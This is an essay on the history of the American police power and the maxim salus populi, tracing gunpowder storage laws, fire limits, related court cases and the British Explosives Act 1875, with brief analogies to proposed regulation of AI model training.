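# The police power and salus populi in the regulation of dangerous trades, property and AI

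## What the police power is and where its maxim comes from

The police power is the general power of an American state to restrict liberty and property for the sake of public health, safety, morals and welfare. In the nineteenth century, American and English authorities limited stocks of gunpowder, banned wooden buildings, moved slaughterhouses away from homes and pulled down houses in the path of a fire. They often acted before anyone was harmed, and often paid the owners nothing. American lawyers defended such measures with the Latin maxim *salus populi suprema lex* ("the welfare of the people is the supreme law").

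A New York case of 1843 shows how strict these laws could be. A merchant named Foote had taken gunpowder into his store to pack it and send it to Mobile for sale. His side argued that an 1830 statute against having or keeping powder did not cover a man who was only passing it along, diligently and in good faith. Cowen, writing for the state's Supreme Court in *Foote v. Fire Department*, found the wording "too plain to be got over". Having the powder in the store was an offence even if the owner meant to remove it at once.

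### The old sense of "police"

"Police" here means the regulation and good order of a community, and has almost nothing to do with constables. Legarre (2007), in *The Historical Background of the Police Power*, traces the word from the Greek *politeia* through Latin and French into eighteenth-century Britain, where it had this meaning, although the English disliked it as a French import. Under the heading "police", Lord Kames's 1757 digest of Scottish statutes lists a rule that every burgh keep ladders for fighting fires and another against sitting in taverns after nine at night. Adam Smith, lecturing in Glasgow a few years later, used the word to cover cleanliness, security and cheap or plentiful goods.

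The English definition that Americans read came from William Blackstone, in *Of Offences Against the Public Health, and the Public Police or Economy*, a chapter of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69). By public police he meant "the due regulation and domestic order of the kingdom", under which people behave "like members of a well-governed family", with good manners and consideration for their neighbours. He admitted that the offences under this heading were a jumble. They include bigamy, gambling, idleness and being a gypsy. They also include keeping too much gunpowder in one place, which Parliament had prohibited by statute and which he classed with the common nuisances. Blackstone thus grouped fire safety with the punishment of vagrants well before any American court used the phrase "police power".

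Blackstone used the term "common nuisance" for what lawyers now call a public nuisance, an act or condition that harms or endangers the community at large and that public authorities may stop. He explained that because a common nuisance troubles everybody, the remedy was a public prosecution rather than a separate lawsuit by each person annoyed.

Scholars disagree about how much the American police power owes to Blackstone's idea of the nation as the king's household. Rodriguez (2024), in *The Police Power in Our Republic's First Century*, thinks they overstate its influence. The men who wrote the first state constitutions had just got rid of a king, and they wanted energetic government without royal prerogative. Rodriguez argues chiefly against the legal scholar Markus Dubber, who derives the American power from the royal one and concludes that nobody can define its limits. Rodriguez seems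 to have the better case on limits, since as early as 1838 a New York court struck down a ban on hay presses because it spared the people who already had one. Dubber's view of the power's ancestry is harder to dismiss, because New York in 1829, Massachusetts in 1836 and later seven other states, by Legarre's count, made "police" a separate division of their statute books.

### From Cicero to the American courts

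The maxim goes back to Cicero's *de Legibus* (*On the Laws*), a dialogue from about 51 BC. Paulson (2014), in *A Painted Republic*, reads the work as an attempt at a written constitution for Rome, which was quite new for its time. The maxim appears in the passage on the consuls, the two chief magistrates, who also commanded the army. The quotation site WIST lists several English translations, which differ in meaning. Barham (1842) translates the line as a statement of fact, that the safety of the people *is* the supreme law, while Zetzel (1999) translates it as an instruction to particular officials: "For them let the safety of the people be the highest law."

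Zetzel is closer to the Latin. The verb is *esto*, "let it be", the form in which Roman drafters wrote commands, and the people commanded are the consuls. That still leaves two ways of taking the line. It could be a duty that Cicero lays on men with enormous power, or it could be the reason why they may have such power at all. (The noun is slippery too. *Salus* covers safety, health and welfare. Translators of Cicero mostly choose "safety", American lawyers often preferred "welfare", and a government can do a good deal more in the name of the second than of the first.)

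In his essay "Of Judicature", Francis Bacon told judges to remember the maxim above all, and added that laws which do not serve the people's welfare are merely captious. He wrongly believed that the maxim came from the Twelve Tables, Rome's oldest code.

John Selden, a lawyer and scholar who lived through the English Civil War, when Parliament's pamphleteers turned the maxim against the king, had had enough of it. No sentence in the world was more abused, he complained in his *Table Talk*, which appeared in 1689, long after his death. People quoted it as if they might abandon the known law whenever that would benefit the public. Selden's answer was grammatical: the word is *esto*, not *est*. On his reading the maxim is advice to lawmakers, who should keep the good of the people in view in all the laws they make, and it gives nobody permission to break a law already made. (He also believed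 in the Twelve Tables.)

John Locke was less worried. In the *Second Treatise of Government* he called the maxim so just and fundamental a rule that a ruler who sincerely follows it "cannot dangerously err". He was discussing a narrow problem. Some English towns had decayed to almost nothing but still sent members to Parliament, and Locke wanted the executive to be able to correct this without waiting for the members to do it themselves. A page later, he opened his chapter on prerogative, the power to act for the public good without a law or even against one. His example was pulling down an innocent man's house because the one next door is burning, which is close to the use Selden had complained about. Locke's assurance holds only if the ruler is sincere, and his remedy for an insincere ruler was, in the end, resistance.

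In America the idea reached the courts in good part through James Kent, a New York judge and professor. In a passage that Legarre reproduces, Kent's *Commentaries on American Law* says that a legislature may forbid slaughterhouses, gunpowder storage, building with combustible materials and burial of the dead in densely populated areas. Kent's grounds were that owners must not use their property to injure their neighbours, and that private interests must yield to the general interests of the community. In 1873 the United States Supreme Court quoted the passage as an account of the police power. The passage mostly fits Selden's reading, because Kent had in mind legislatures passing general rules in advance. Locke's example of the burning street reappeared in a different branch of the law, which excused officials who destroyed property in an emergency.

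### Two maxims that come apart

The first of Kent's two grounds is expressed in the maxim *sic utere tuo ut alienum non laedas* (use your own so as not to injure another's). It justifies restraint only to prevent harm to others, which is enough to support many restrictions. In 1826 a Presbyterian church in New York objected when the city stopped it from burying its dead on land that it held under a promise of quiet enjoyment. The court held that the promise did not prevent the ban, because it would be unreasonable in the extreme to leave the church free to endanger the lives of citizens generally. The graves were the supposed source of the danger, so the narrow maxim covers the case.

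It does not cover an example from Emmerich de Vattel, the Swiss jurist whose 1758 treatise American politicians and lawyers often cited. Vattel wrote that if a country has plenty of vines and too little corn, the sovereign may forbid people to plant vines in fields fit for tillage. Since a vineyard injures nobody, only *salus populi* can justify denying its owner the use he wanted because the country needs bread. Vattel went further and allowed the magistrate, for a sufficiently important reason, to make a man sell whatever provisions his family did not need, at a price the magistrate fixed.

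American states asked for sacrifices of this kind mostly when they were building things. Rodriguez quotes a court on a Pittsburgh congregation whose church became useless after the city lowered the street. The congregation had harmed no one, and nearby owners gained enormously. The judges called the result an injustice but awarded no compensation. They held that the constitution promised payment only for property "taken" under eminent domain, the state's power to take private property for public use if it compensates the owner, and that ruining the church did not count as taking it.

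Rodriguez's larger claim is that over the century the courts moved from *sic utere tuo* towards *salus populi*. In the early cases a police regulation looks like a neighbour's nuisance suit brought on behalf of everybody. When New York's judges upheld a rule in 1827 about how boats could tie up at a dock, they spoke of "protecting the rights of all concerned". By 1835 Maine's court was upholding severe restrictions on wooden buildings as necessary for the "good order" of the body politic. By 1851, the year of the Massachusetts wharf case *Commonwealth v. Alger*, Rodriguez sees *sic utere tuo* fading as a foundation for the police power. In 1855 Vermont's Chief Justice Redfield held that the state could make railways pay for cattle killed where the company had put up no cattle guards. He wrote that persons and property are subject to "all kinds of restraints and burdens" for the general comfort,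 health and prosperity of the state.

The judges' language changed, but it is less clear that the restrictions did. A wooden house in a crowded town is a fire risk to the people next door, and a railway without cattle guards kills cows. Restrictions on both fit under *sic utere tuo* as long as "injure" includes "put at risk", and Redfield cited that narrow maxim in the same opinion. Rodriguez acknowledges that the shift was not sharp and that judges went back and forth between the two ideas until well into the Progressive era. William Novak, the leading historian of the subject, finds *salus populi* at the centre of American law from early on. The public works are better evidence for Rodriguez than the safety laws, because the owners who lost out to them could not plausibly be called a danger.

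So the regulation of dangerous trades depends heavily on what counts as an injury. Foote's powder could not hurt anyone unless it exploded. If an owner injures his neighbours only when his store explodes, or when somebody proves that his particular store is likely to, then *sic utere tuo* is a weak basis for a rule about possession. But if exposing them to the risk of an explosion is already an injury, the legislature can ban the stock outright under that maxim and hardly needs the broader one.

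### Who held the power

The American colonies claimed control of their "internal polity" before they claimed independence. Legarre recounts that at the First Continental Congress in 1774 they were willing to let Parliament regulate their external commerce but wanted to regulate the rest themselves. Several of the first state constitutions then declared that the people had the sole right to regulate the state's internal police. At the federal convention of 1787, Roger Sherman of Connecticut proposed protecting the states' internal police in the national Constitution. Gouverneur Morris replied that it *ought* to be infringed in many cases, such as paper money, and Sherman's proposal failed.

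The convention instead gave Congress a list of powers. The Tenth Amendment then reserved everything not delegated to the United States, nor forbidden to the states, to the states or the people. A state legislature therefore needed no clause authorising it to regulate gunpowder. State constitutions are documents "of limit, not of grant", in the words of Rodriguez's earlier essay, *The Inscrutable (yet Irrepressible) State Police Power*, and the legislature could act unless something stopped it. Congress had to rely on an item on its list, such as commerce among the states. In the twentieth century the courts came to read that item very broadly, but the Supreme Court still denied in 1995 that Congress has a general police power. Towns had whatever powers the legislature had delegated to them by charter or statute, so New York's Fire Department could pursue Foote only because the state had passed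 the Act of 1830.

The phrase "police power" entered Supreme Court law in *Brown v. Maryland* (1827). Maryland required importers to buy a fifty-dollar licence before they could sell foreign goods wholesale. The importers argued that they had already bought the right to sell by paying federal duty. Maryland's lawyers warned that, on this argument, an importer could carry gunpowder into the middle of a city and the state would be helpless. Marshall rejected that inference. He wrote that directing the removal of gunpowder was "a branch of the police power", which remained, and ought to remain, with the states. An order to store powder out of town raises no revenue, so it cannot be a duty on imports. The licence fee was in effect such a duty, and the Court struck it down.

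Marshall named the power but did not define it, because he needed it only to mark where federal authority stopped. Roger Taney, one of Maryland's lawyers in the case, later succeeded him as Chief Justice. In 1847 Taney defined the police powers as "nothing more or less than the powers of government inherent in every sovereignty", which hardly distinguishes them from other government powers. By that definition, setting up a court or recording a deed is as much an exercise of the police power as a quarantine. The narrower sense, a power over health, safety and morals, has lasted better. Legarre dates the term's general use among lawyers to the 1880s, so many of the officials who inspected powder and condemned wooden sheds earlier in the century probably never used it.

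England had the same kinds of law but no doctrine of police power. Because Parliament was sovereign, no court could ask what power entitled it to limit the gunpowder in a warehouse. Colonial legislatures elsewhere in the Empire could make laws for the "peace, order, and good government" of their territories. This power was just as broad, but British lawyers never named it. Americans needed a name because they had divided the power to make laws between the federal and state governments and let judges enforce the division.

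Proposals to restrict dangerous AI development raise the same question as Foote's store. A law that forbids a company to train a very capable model, or requires it to get permission first, restricts an owner who may not have injured anyone, because of a danger that officials may be unable to prove in advance. Its defenders have to say whether imposing that risk already injures others or whether they are relying on the welfare of the people. In the United States, they also have to say which government may act.

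## Limits on place, quantity and materials: gunpowder and wooden buildings

The gunpowder act of 1784 was a predecessor of the statute under which New York's Fire Department pursued Foote. The legislature passed it a few months after the British army left the city. Its text is in *Respondents’ Supplemental Appendix*, a collection of old weapons laws that New York City's lawyers gave the Supreme Court while defending a modern handgun rule. The only reason the drafters gave for the act was that storing powder in the city endangered the city.

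Nobody could keep more than 28 pounds of gunpowder in any one place within a mile north of City Hall. City Hall then stood on Wall Street, so the zone covered practically the whole town. The owner had to divide the 28 pounds among four stone jugs or tin canisters, each holding at most seven pounds. Any powder over the 28-pound limit had to go to the public magazine at the Fresh Water, a pond on the northern edge of the town.

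The act had separate rules for ships, which brought in much of the powder. A captain arriving from sea with powder in his cargo had to land it within 24 hours and before bringing the ship alongside any wharf. He had to send it ashore by boat, at the East River shipyards or well up the Hudson, and it then went into a magazine. Anyone moving powder through the streets had to carry it in a tight, hooped cask covered with a bag or leather case so that none spilled.

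An offender lost the powder and paid £50 for every hundredweight (112 pounds), "and in that proportion for a greater or lesser quantity". The act does not make clear whether the fine fell on all the powder or only on the excess over the permitted 28 pounds. It forbids any quantity "exceeding twenty-eight pounds weight" and then forfeits "all such gun powder", which could mean either. A shopkeeper with 140 pounds in one place would owe £50 if the fine fell on the excess, or £62 10s if it fell on the whole. A separate clause takes away the permitted 28 pounds, with no fine, if the owner has not put them in the proper jugs. This is weak evidence that the drafters treated the lawful 28 pounds separately, because they needed the clause on either reading to deal with someone who held only 28 pounds and kept it all in one barrel.

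The fine and the powder both went to whoever informed on the shopkeeper and sued him, provided that the informer started within two months. A neighbour could therefore earn at least £50 and a hundredweight of gunpowder. (He could not take it home, of course.)

The act also let officials search for powder before anything had gone wrong. If an inhabitant swore to a reasonable cause for suspicion, the mayor, the recorder or any two justices of the peace could issue a search warrant. It covered any building in the zone by daylight, any ship within 48 hours of its arrival, and any ship once it had come alongside a wharf. Searchers could seize the powder they found and had twelve hours to take it to a magazine, where it stayed until the magistrates decided whether the owner had forfeited it. The owner could not sue over its detention in the meantime. One proviso barred anybody with a powder warrant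 from using it to serve civil process, presumably to stop creditors from using the searches to pursue debtors.

### The English acts

Parliament had learned decades earlier how dealers get round such a limit. Hooper's *History of Explosives Legislation* describes an Act of 1719 that allowed nobody more than 600 pounds of powder in London, Westminster and their suburbs, or within three miles of the Tower or St James's Palace. Dealers could exceed the limit by dividing their houses and warehouses into small compartments. In 1725 Parliament legislated against the partitions and cut the allowance to 200 pounds. New York's phrase "in any one place" did not clearly close this gap, since a shopkeeper could argue that two rented cellars were two places. People can try the same manoeuvre with any threshold on something divisible, including the limits some recent laws set on training compute, the number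 of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model.

Later Acts regulated the transport of gunpowder as well as its storage. By 1749 a wagon could carry no more than 2,000 pounds and a barge no more than 5,000. In 1772 Parliament also regulated manufacture. It banned stamp mills, which pounded the ingredients, and allowed no more than 40 pounds of powder under one pair of millstones at a time. It exempted mills on the King's land, so the rules for private makers did not apply to the state's later works at Waltham Abbey.

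The 1772 Act opened by declaring that gunpowder manufacture was "necessary to be encouraged", and governments continued to want more powder even as they restricted it. In 1651 Massachusetts forbade anyone to ship powder out of the colony without a licence from two magistrates, except what a vessel needed for its own defence. New Jersey had inspectors test powder in 1776 because bad powder was dangerous in wartime (Clark 2024, *“Proven” Safety Regulations*). The Massachusetts and New Jersey laws protected the supply and quality of powder but did nothing for the people who lived next to it, so a list of "gunpowder laws" that includes them without distinction overstates how much fire regulation there was.

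The quantity limits kept large stocks of gunpowder out of central London, so they accumulated elsewhere. On 1 October 1864, two barges loading at a magazine on the marshes at Erith, down the Thames from the city, exploded and destroyed the magazine. People felt the shock 50 miles away. Colonel Moody, an army engineer, inspected the other magazines nearby and found a door open with nobody in charge, a man walking past smoking a pipe, and boys going from magazine to magazine selling matches.

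An Act of 1860 had already set rules for keeping gunpowder, including rules on lightning rods for magazines. Hooper thinks its most serious defect was that it was hard to enforce. The Explosives Act 1875 dealt with that through licences and permanent inspectors.

### Chicago and Boston

Chicago's ordinance of 1851 banned keeping, selling or giving away gunpowder or guncotton (an explosive made from cotton and acid) "in any quantity" without written permission from the common council or the mayor. The city would grant no more than four permits in a block. If more people applied, it chose among them by ballot.

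A permit holder could keep up to 50 pounds of powder at one time, in tin canisters of no more than 13 pounds each. He had to store them away from fires and lamps, where they would be easy to remove if the building caught fire. He also had to hang a sign at his front door with the words "gun powder and gun cotton" in large letters. After the lamps were lit in the evening, he could sell powder only in sealed canisters.

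Chicago's cap on permits limited the total amount of gunpowder on a block, which New York's act had not attempted. Ten New York shopkeepers in a row could lawfully hold 28 pounds each, or 280 pounds in all, and an eleventh could open next door with another 28. Chicago allowed four permits per block at 50 pounds each, so no block could lawfully contain more than 200 pounds, however many people wanted to sell it. The risk to a family from an explosion depends on the total stock nearby, so the Chicago rule fits the danger better. It is harsher on the fifth shopkeeper, who may be as careful as the other four but gets no permit after losing the ballot.

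Read literally, the ordinance also required a permit for the powder in a hunter's flask. St. Paul, Minnesota, copied it almost word for word in 1858, but the council added an exception for one pound of powder kept for the owner's own use, apparently to avoid this problem. It also added a five-dollar fee for everyone else.

A Massachusetts act of 1783 forbade people to bring loaded firearms or cannon into any house, barn, shop or other building in Boston, because a loaded gun in a burning building could go off and injure the people fighting the fire. The penalty was £10, and the firewards, the town's fire officers, could seize the gun. An act of 1746 had already banned firing guns loaded with shot or ball in the town or harbour, after what the legislature called "indiscreet firing" had killed and maimed people. Both acts applied to everybody, including people who had never hurt anyone with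 a gun.

### Fire limits

Towns regulated wooden buildings in much the same way, forbidding or restricting them within a district called the fire limits. Boston had a similar rule early on. After a run of disastrous fires, the Massachusetts legislature required in 1692 that all but the smallest new buildings in the town have walls of brick or stone and roofs of slate or tile. Nineteenth-century ordinances typically drew a boundary around the crowded part of a town and banned new wooden buildings inside it.

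Owners of wooden buildings already inside the boundary could usually keep using them, but often could not enlarge them, move them to another lot inside the limits, or rebuild them after serious damage. In Detroit, for example, the council refused to let a man named Brady repair his wooden building after a fire, and his insurer argued that it owed him only the cost of the repairs. Michigan's Supreme Court held in 1863 that he could claim for a total loss, since the ordinance had made the remains useless to him as a building.

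Exempting existing buildings was politically sensible but did little for safety in the short run, because the most dangerous houses in the district were already there. It also favoured owners who had built early. New York's hay-press ban had failed because of a similar favour, but courts generally accepted it for buildings. The difference makes some sense, because a town could do without hay presses, while pulling down every wooden house would have left much of the population homeless.

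In *Respublica v. Duquet* (1799), the leading early case, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a Philadelphia ordinance, authorized by the legislature, against wooden buildings. The judges were willing in principle to strike down a statute, but only if it clearly violated the constitution, and they saw no violation here.

Maine's court gave fuller reasons in *Wadleigh v. Gilman* (1835), which concerned a similar ordinance in Bangor. Chief Justice Weston's opinion distinguished eminent domain from regulating how an owner uses his property, for which the public need not pay. He added that an inconvenienced owner receives compensation of a sort because he shares in the general advantage. This is a fair argument for a merchant whose brick store stands among other brick stores, but it is much weaker for the owner of an empty lot who can afford timber but not brick, because he will have no building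 to protect.

After the great fire of 1871, Chicago's new mayor, Joseph Medill, wanted to ban wooden buildings throughout the city. German immigrants from the North Side, many of whom had owned wooden cottages and meant to rebuild them, marched on City Hall in January 1872, and the council exempted large areas from the ban. After a second serious fire in 1874, insurance companies pressed the council to act, and it extended the ban to the whole city. The courts had established decades earlier that cities could ban wooden buildings, but the council had hesitated to use this power against so many voters of modest means.

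### Quantity in place of carelessness

The powder acts and the fire limits both based liability on quantity or material, without requiring proof of carelessness or injury. To convict the shopkeeper with 140 pounds of powder, an informer had to prove only how much it weighed and where it was kept. The shopkeeper could not defend himself by showing that he kept his powder in a dry cellar, never smoked and had traded for twenty years without an accident.

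Such a rule restricts some people who pose little danger and misses others who pose a lot. New York's 1784 act allowed a person to keep 28 pounds of gunpowder in seven-pound jugs, even next to a stove. Legislatures accepted this imprecision because the alternative was to argue about each owner's habits, usually after an explosion.

In *People v. Sands* (1806), the defendants had kept fifty barrels of gunpowder in a Brooklyn building close to houses and a public street. A barrel normally held about 100 pounds, so this was roughly 180 times what a New York shopkeeper could keep. Brooklyn lay across the East River, outside the zone of the 1784 act, so the prosecutor had to rely on the common law of public nuisance. The court held that keeping powder near houses was not a nuisance in itself, so the indictment had to charge that the defendants kept it carelessly, which it did not.

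Not all judges agreed. Blackstone had taken the stricter view, although he could cite a statute. Tennessee's Supreme Court held in 1851 that a powder magazine in a populous part of Nashville was a nuisance however well its owner ran it. New York itself moved partway toward the stricter view in *Myers v. Malcolm* (1844). A carpenter's shop in Syracuse had caught fire in 1841 with kegs of powder inside, and the explosion killed more than twenty people. Myers sued the powder's owner, and the court accepted that a large quantity in an insecure wooden building, among other buildings, was a nuisance.

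The common law could reach the same result as a statute, but it did so case by case, through arguments about how much powder was too much and how insecure a building had to be. In this case, it did so only after the shop had exploded. The 1784 legislature instead set a limit of twenty-eight pounds. The figure was arbitrary, since there is probably no exact weight at which powder becomes dangerous, but a shopkeeper could know the limit before he ordered his stock, and a magistrate could apply it without waiting for a fire.

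### Powder laws in gun cases

American courts have recently taken great interest in early gunpowder laws because of the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. A state that wants to restrict guns must now find similar old laws, and gunpowder limits are among the few founding-era rules that restricted what people could keep in their homes.

Gunpowder storage laws came up in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), in which the Supreme Court struck down Washington's ban on keeping handguns at home. Justice Breyer, dissenting, argued that founding-era cities had burdened self-defence for the sake of public safety. Householders who had to keep their powder in a special container or on the top floor could not load quickly, and Boston also banned loaded guns from buildings. Justice Scalia replied for the majority that the storage rules were fire-safety laws and burdened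 self-defence far less than a ban on handguns. He doubted that Boston would have punished a man who loaded his gun to meet an intruder, and he declined to let one city's law outweigh the rest of the evidence.

Scalia was surely right that New York's limit put little burden on self-defense. At around 120 grains of powder to a musket charge, 28 pounds is enough for more than 1,600 shots, so the limit affected merchants but hardly anyone who only wanted to defend his house. Boston is Breyer's better example, because the act there applied to the gun itself.

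Since *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), Clark explains, the government must show that any restriction on conduct covered by the Second Amendment's text fits the nation's tradition of firearm regulation. Judges compare how and why the old and new laws burden armed self-defence. The state needs a historical analogue but not a "historical twin". In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Court repeated that the old laws stand for principles, and it mentioned firearm storage rules among the regulations in force at the founding.

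Gunpowder storage laws seem like a natural precedent for limits on magazines, the devices that feed cartridges into a gun. A magazine cap limits the quantity in each container, as did New York's seven-pound limit on jugs of powder. In *Ocean State Tactical v. Rhode Island* (2024), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the comparison. The judges reasoned that no one at the founding could shoot dozens of people in a few minutes, but a large store of powder could kill many people at once, and governments had responded by limiting how much a person could keep or put in one container. The Ninth Circuit used a related argument in *Duncan v. Bonta* in March 2025, when it upheld California's magazine limit partly on a tradition of regulating the components that a gun needs to fire.

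The Third Circuit disagreed on 17 July 2026, when it struck down New Jersey's bans on semi-automatic rifles and on magazines holding more than ten rounds. It was the first time a federal appeals court had rejected a state ban on assault weapons, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Third Circuit Strikes Down New Jersey’s Restrictions on Semi-Automatic Rifles* (2026). New Jersey had offered the powder-storage laws as its founding-era analogues. The majority answered that those laws were meant to prevent fires, whereas New Jersey's bans were meant to prevent shootings. The judges also gave most weight to the founding era and set aside later laws that departed from it. On that approach, the Chicago ordinance of 1851 comes too late to help New Jersey, even though its ban on powder "in any quantity" imposed a far heavier burden than anything New York had done. The court has stayed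 its ruling, and the state was seeking Supreme Court review in August, according to Knapp's *New Jersey assault weapons ban remains in effect* (2026).

Eight days before the New Jersey decision, the Seventh Circuit upheld Illinois's restrictions on AR-15 rifles and thirty-round magazines. St. Eve (2026), in *Barnett v. Raoul*, relied on nineteenth-century laws against Bowie knives, large fighting knives that legislatures singled out because people used them to kill. The judge accepted the state's purpose as protecting the public from weapons that pose a special danger, but rejected the broader purpose of protecting communities because every gun law does that.

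Her point about generality explains why the courts split over gunpowder. The First Circuit thought the old laws were meant to stop one person's stock from killing many people, which is much the same purpose as a magazine cap's. The Third Circuit thought they were meant to prevent fires, which a magazine cap does not do. The Third Circuit's description is closer to what the legislators of 1784 wrote and is probably the better history. But it would leave a legislature with very little to cite whenever a weapon creates a danger that nobody faced in 1791, and *Bruen* called for a more nuanced approach when technology has changed dramatically. St. Eve thought a lone gunman who can fire almost sixty rounds in a minute was such a case, while the Third Circuit majority thought the misuse of weapons was an old problem.

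The Supreme Court's most recent decisions lean towards requiring a close match between modern and historical laws. In *United States v. Hemani* (June 2026), the law firm McGuireWoods reported, the Court rejected the government's use of old laws about habitual drunkards to justify prosecuting a marijuana user for having a gun. St. Eve quotes the Court's remark that a modern law is likelier to survive the more closely it mirrors an established analogue "in purpose and operation". By that standard, gunpowder laws are most useful for defending rules about accidents. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Brief of the Defendants-Appellees* (2023) included powder and firearm storage laws among the precedents for the state's handgun safety standards. In *Heller* the Court had said that its reasoning did not threaten storage laws meant to prevent accidents. On 30 June 2026 the Court agreed to hear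 two cases about bans on semi-automatic rifles, *Viramontes v. Cook County* and *Grant v. Higgins*, which may settle how broadly judges can describe an old law's purpose.

*The Police Power and the Authority to Regulate Firearms in Early America* (Cornell, 2021) describes the control of gunpowder, including ordinances that let officials search for it, as one of the most far-reaching uses of the police power in American history. Cornell argues that the founding generation saw the people's right to regulate their internal police as the foundation of their other rights, and that *Heller* imported a modern idea of rights as barriers against government.

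Churchill (2007), in *Gun Regulation, the Police Power, and the Right to Keep Arms*, surveyed the colonial and state statutes up to 1815 and concluded that governments regulated how people used guns and where they stored powder, but did not interfere with a citizen's ownership of his gun. He gave weight to the decline of impressment, the practice of taking private guns for public service in an emergency. New Jersey dropped it from its militia law in 1781, Virginia in 1784 and North Carolina in 1786.

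Cornell is persuasive about the breadth of the power over gunpowder but less persuasive about guns. He writes that Marshall made "firearms and ammunition" the leading example of the police power in *Brown v. Maryland*, but Marshall's sentence was about the removal of gunpowder and did not mention firearms. The passage Cornell quotes from the 1851 wharf case, *Commonwealth v. Alger*, is also about warehouses full of gunpowder. A power to remove gunpowder from a town does not obviously include a power to remove guns. Churchill's boundary fits most of the statutes better, though the Boston act of 1783 is a difficult case for it, because a man who kept a loaded gun in his house could lose the gun.

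## Licences, inspectors and emission limits: explosives, alkali works and steamboats

On 2 October 1874, shortly before five in the morning, a barge called the *Tilbury* blew up under Macclesfield Bridge on the Regent's Canal in London. According to Holland's *Blow-Up Bridge* (2002), it was carrying about five tons of gunpowder, two or three barrels of petroleum and some general goods. The powder was on its way from Waltham Abbey to Codnor Park, near Nottingham, for blasting. The explosion killed the three people on board and demolished the bridge, and part of the keel went through the roof of a house about 300 yards away. The canal runs through a cutting there, which limited the damage by sending much of the blast upwards.

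Vivian Majendie, an artillery officer, had been the government's inspector of explosives since 1871. The Onion Bargee (2014), a canal blog, reprints an account of how he handled the inquest. He waited until the bargemen and the canal company's officials had explained how they stowed the cargo. He then demonstrated that vapour from benzoline, a light petroleum spirit, had exploded first and set off the gunpowder. The cabin had an open fire and a lamp. The jury accepted his explanation, found the Grand Junction Canal Company guilty of gross negligence and called the existing laws "entirely inadequate". (The company charged twice its normal rate for carrying gunpowder, Holland notes, but nothing extra for benzoline.)

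The Explosives Act became law the following June. The barge explosion probably helped the Bill through, but it did not start the process. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that the Commons had appointed a select committee on explosives in April 1874, almost six months before the explosion. Richard Cross, the Home Secretary, said that most of the Bill came from a committee's report, and the Bill's sponsor in the Lords relied on Majendie's inquiries. According to Waltham Abbey Royal Gunpowder Mills' *Explosives Acts*, an article by a man who once worked in explosives licensing, public concern about the barge made Parliament hurry.

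The Bill also did not cover petroleum, the substance that had exploded first. Hansard records that when a member asked about this, Cross said he would propose extending an older Act instead. The new law addressed the problem by requiring every canal company that carried gunpowder to make byelaws for it, which could forbid boats to carry gunpowder alongside other goods.

### One application, step by step

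Before 1875, local magistrates licensed gunpowder factories. Cross complained that they were sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict, because they were mostly country gentlemen with no real knowledge of the dangers. The *Explosives Act, 1875* (Irish Statute Book) therefore required a manufacturer who wanted to build a new gunpowder factory to apply to the Home Office first.

The applicant drafted a licence and submitted it to the Secretary of State with a scale plan of the site. For each building, the draft had to state its distance from its neighbours, the work to be done there, and the maximum amount of powder and number of workers allowed inside at one time. Since no owner could rule out an explosion, it was sensible to limit how many people would be inside a building if one happened. The Secretary of State could reject, amend or approve the draft.

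Approval only allowed the manufacturer to ask the local authority to assent to the site. He had to advertise the hearing at least a month ahead, and anyone who gave a week's notice could object there. If the authority thought an objection frivolous, the objector had to pay the applicant's costs. The authority could agree, refuse or attach conditions. A manufacturer dissatisfied with the decision could appeal to the Secretary of State, who could grant the licence anyway, so the neighbours had no veto.

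The manufacturer could then build the factory, but he could not start work until the Secretary of State had confirmed that it was sufficiently complete and matched the licence. If he later broke the terms of the licence, he could forfeit the powder and be fined up to £50, plus up to £50 for each day the breach continued.

General rules also applied to every gunpowder factory. No iron or steel could be left exposed in a building where it might touch the powder and strike a spark. The owner had to keep out matches and grit, for example by searching his workers or dressing them in clothes without pockets. He had to display at each building the amount of powder it was allowed to hold. He also had to write special rules for his workers and get the Home Office to approve them.

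Inspectors could enter a factory at any hour of the day or night and take samples. Nobody with a business interest in explosives, even a patent, could be an inspector. If an inspector found something unnecessarily dangerous that no rule covered, he could require the owner to fix it. The owner could demand arbitration, and if he lost he had twenty days to comply before he faced fines of up to £20 a day. This protected owners from unreasonable demands, but an inspector could not use this power to stop a dangerous process immediately.

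Owners had to report every fire or explosion at a factory, even if it hurt nobody. After a fatal explosion, the coroner normally had to adjourn the inquest until someone from the Home Office could attend, and the Secretary of State had to publish the inspectors' accident reports. *Circumstances attending an Explosion of Gunpowder* (Lloyd, 1902) reports on a death at an ironmonger's shop in Marple, near Stockport. The powder exploded on 26 April and killed Robert Lee, who managed the shop for his father. Lloyd, one of the inspectors, attended the inquest on 2 May and sent in his report on 5 June.

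The Lees had needed no licence. The Act required Home Office licences only for factories and large magazines. A mine could store up to two tons under a licence from its local authority, and a shopkeeper only had to register. He could then keep up to 200 pounds in a separate building, but only 50 in a house unless he had a fireproof safe. Anyone could keep up to 30 pounds for private use without telling the authorities. Adjoining premises with the same occupier counted as one place, so he could not multiply his allowance by putting up partitions, as London dealers had done in the 1720s.

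### Old factories and new explosives

Existing factories escaped most of this procedure. If the owner applied within three months of the Act's commencement, the Secretary of State had to give him a "continuing certificate", and the neighbours had no hearing. The certificate allowed him to keep as much powder as an earlier law or licence permitted. If neither had set a limit, he could keep as much as his magazine could hold on 1 January 1875. Cross introduced the Bill eight weeks after that date, so an owner could not get a bigger allowance by enlarging his magazine in response.

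The Act's First Schedule, also in the Irish Statute Book, set quantity limits for these older factories, while a new factory's licence set its own. An owner could put 50 pounds of sporting or government powder under one pair of millstones, or 60 pounds of inferior powder. He could press ten hundredweight (1,120 pounds) at a time, break twelve hundredweight into grains and dry fifty hundredweight in one stove. The main magazine normally had to stand at least 140 yards from the mills. In 1772 Parliament had allowed only 40 pounds under the millstones, so the 1875 law was looser on that point.

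Like the exemption for old wooden houses, the certificates spared the factories most likely to be in the wrong place. But the Act let these factories disappear gradually. A certificate normally lapsed if the owner stopped work for two years. If a building blew up after an inspector had warned that it was too close to something outside the factory, the owner could rebuild it only where the Secretary of State thought reasonable.

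New explosives needed a different approach because Parliament could not write rules for substances that nobody had yet invented. Since 1869, the Home Office had licensed nitroglycerine case by case. According to Hansard, Henry Bruce, Home Secretary at the time, later told the Commons that it had based the first licences on a report by the chemist Professor Miller. The 1875 Act generalised this by defining an explosive as any substance made or used "to produce a practical effect by explosion", whether or not it resembled gunpowder. A new compound therefore came under the licensing system as soon as someone made it for that purpose.

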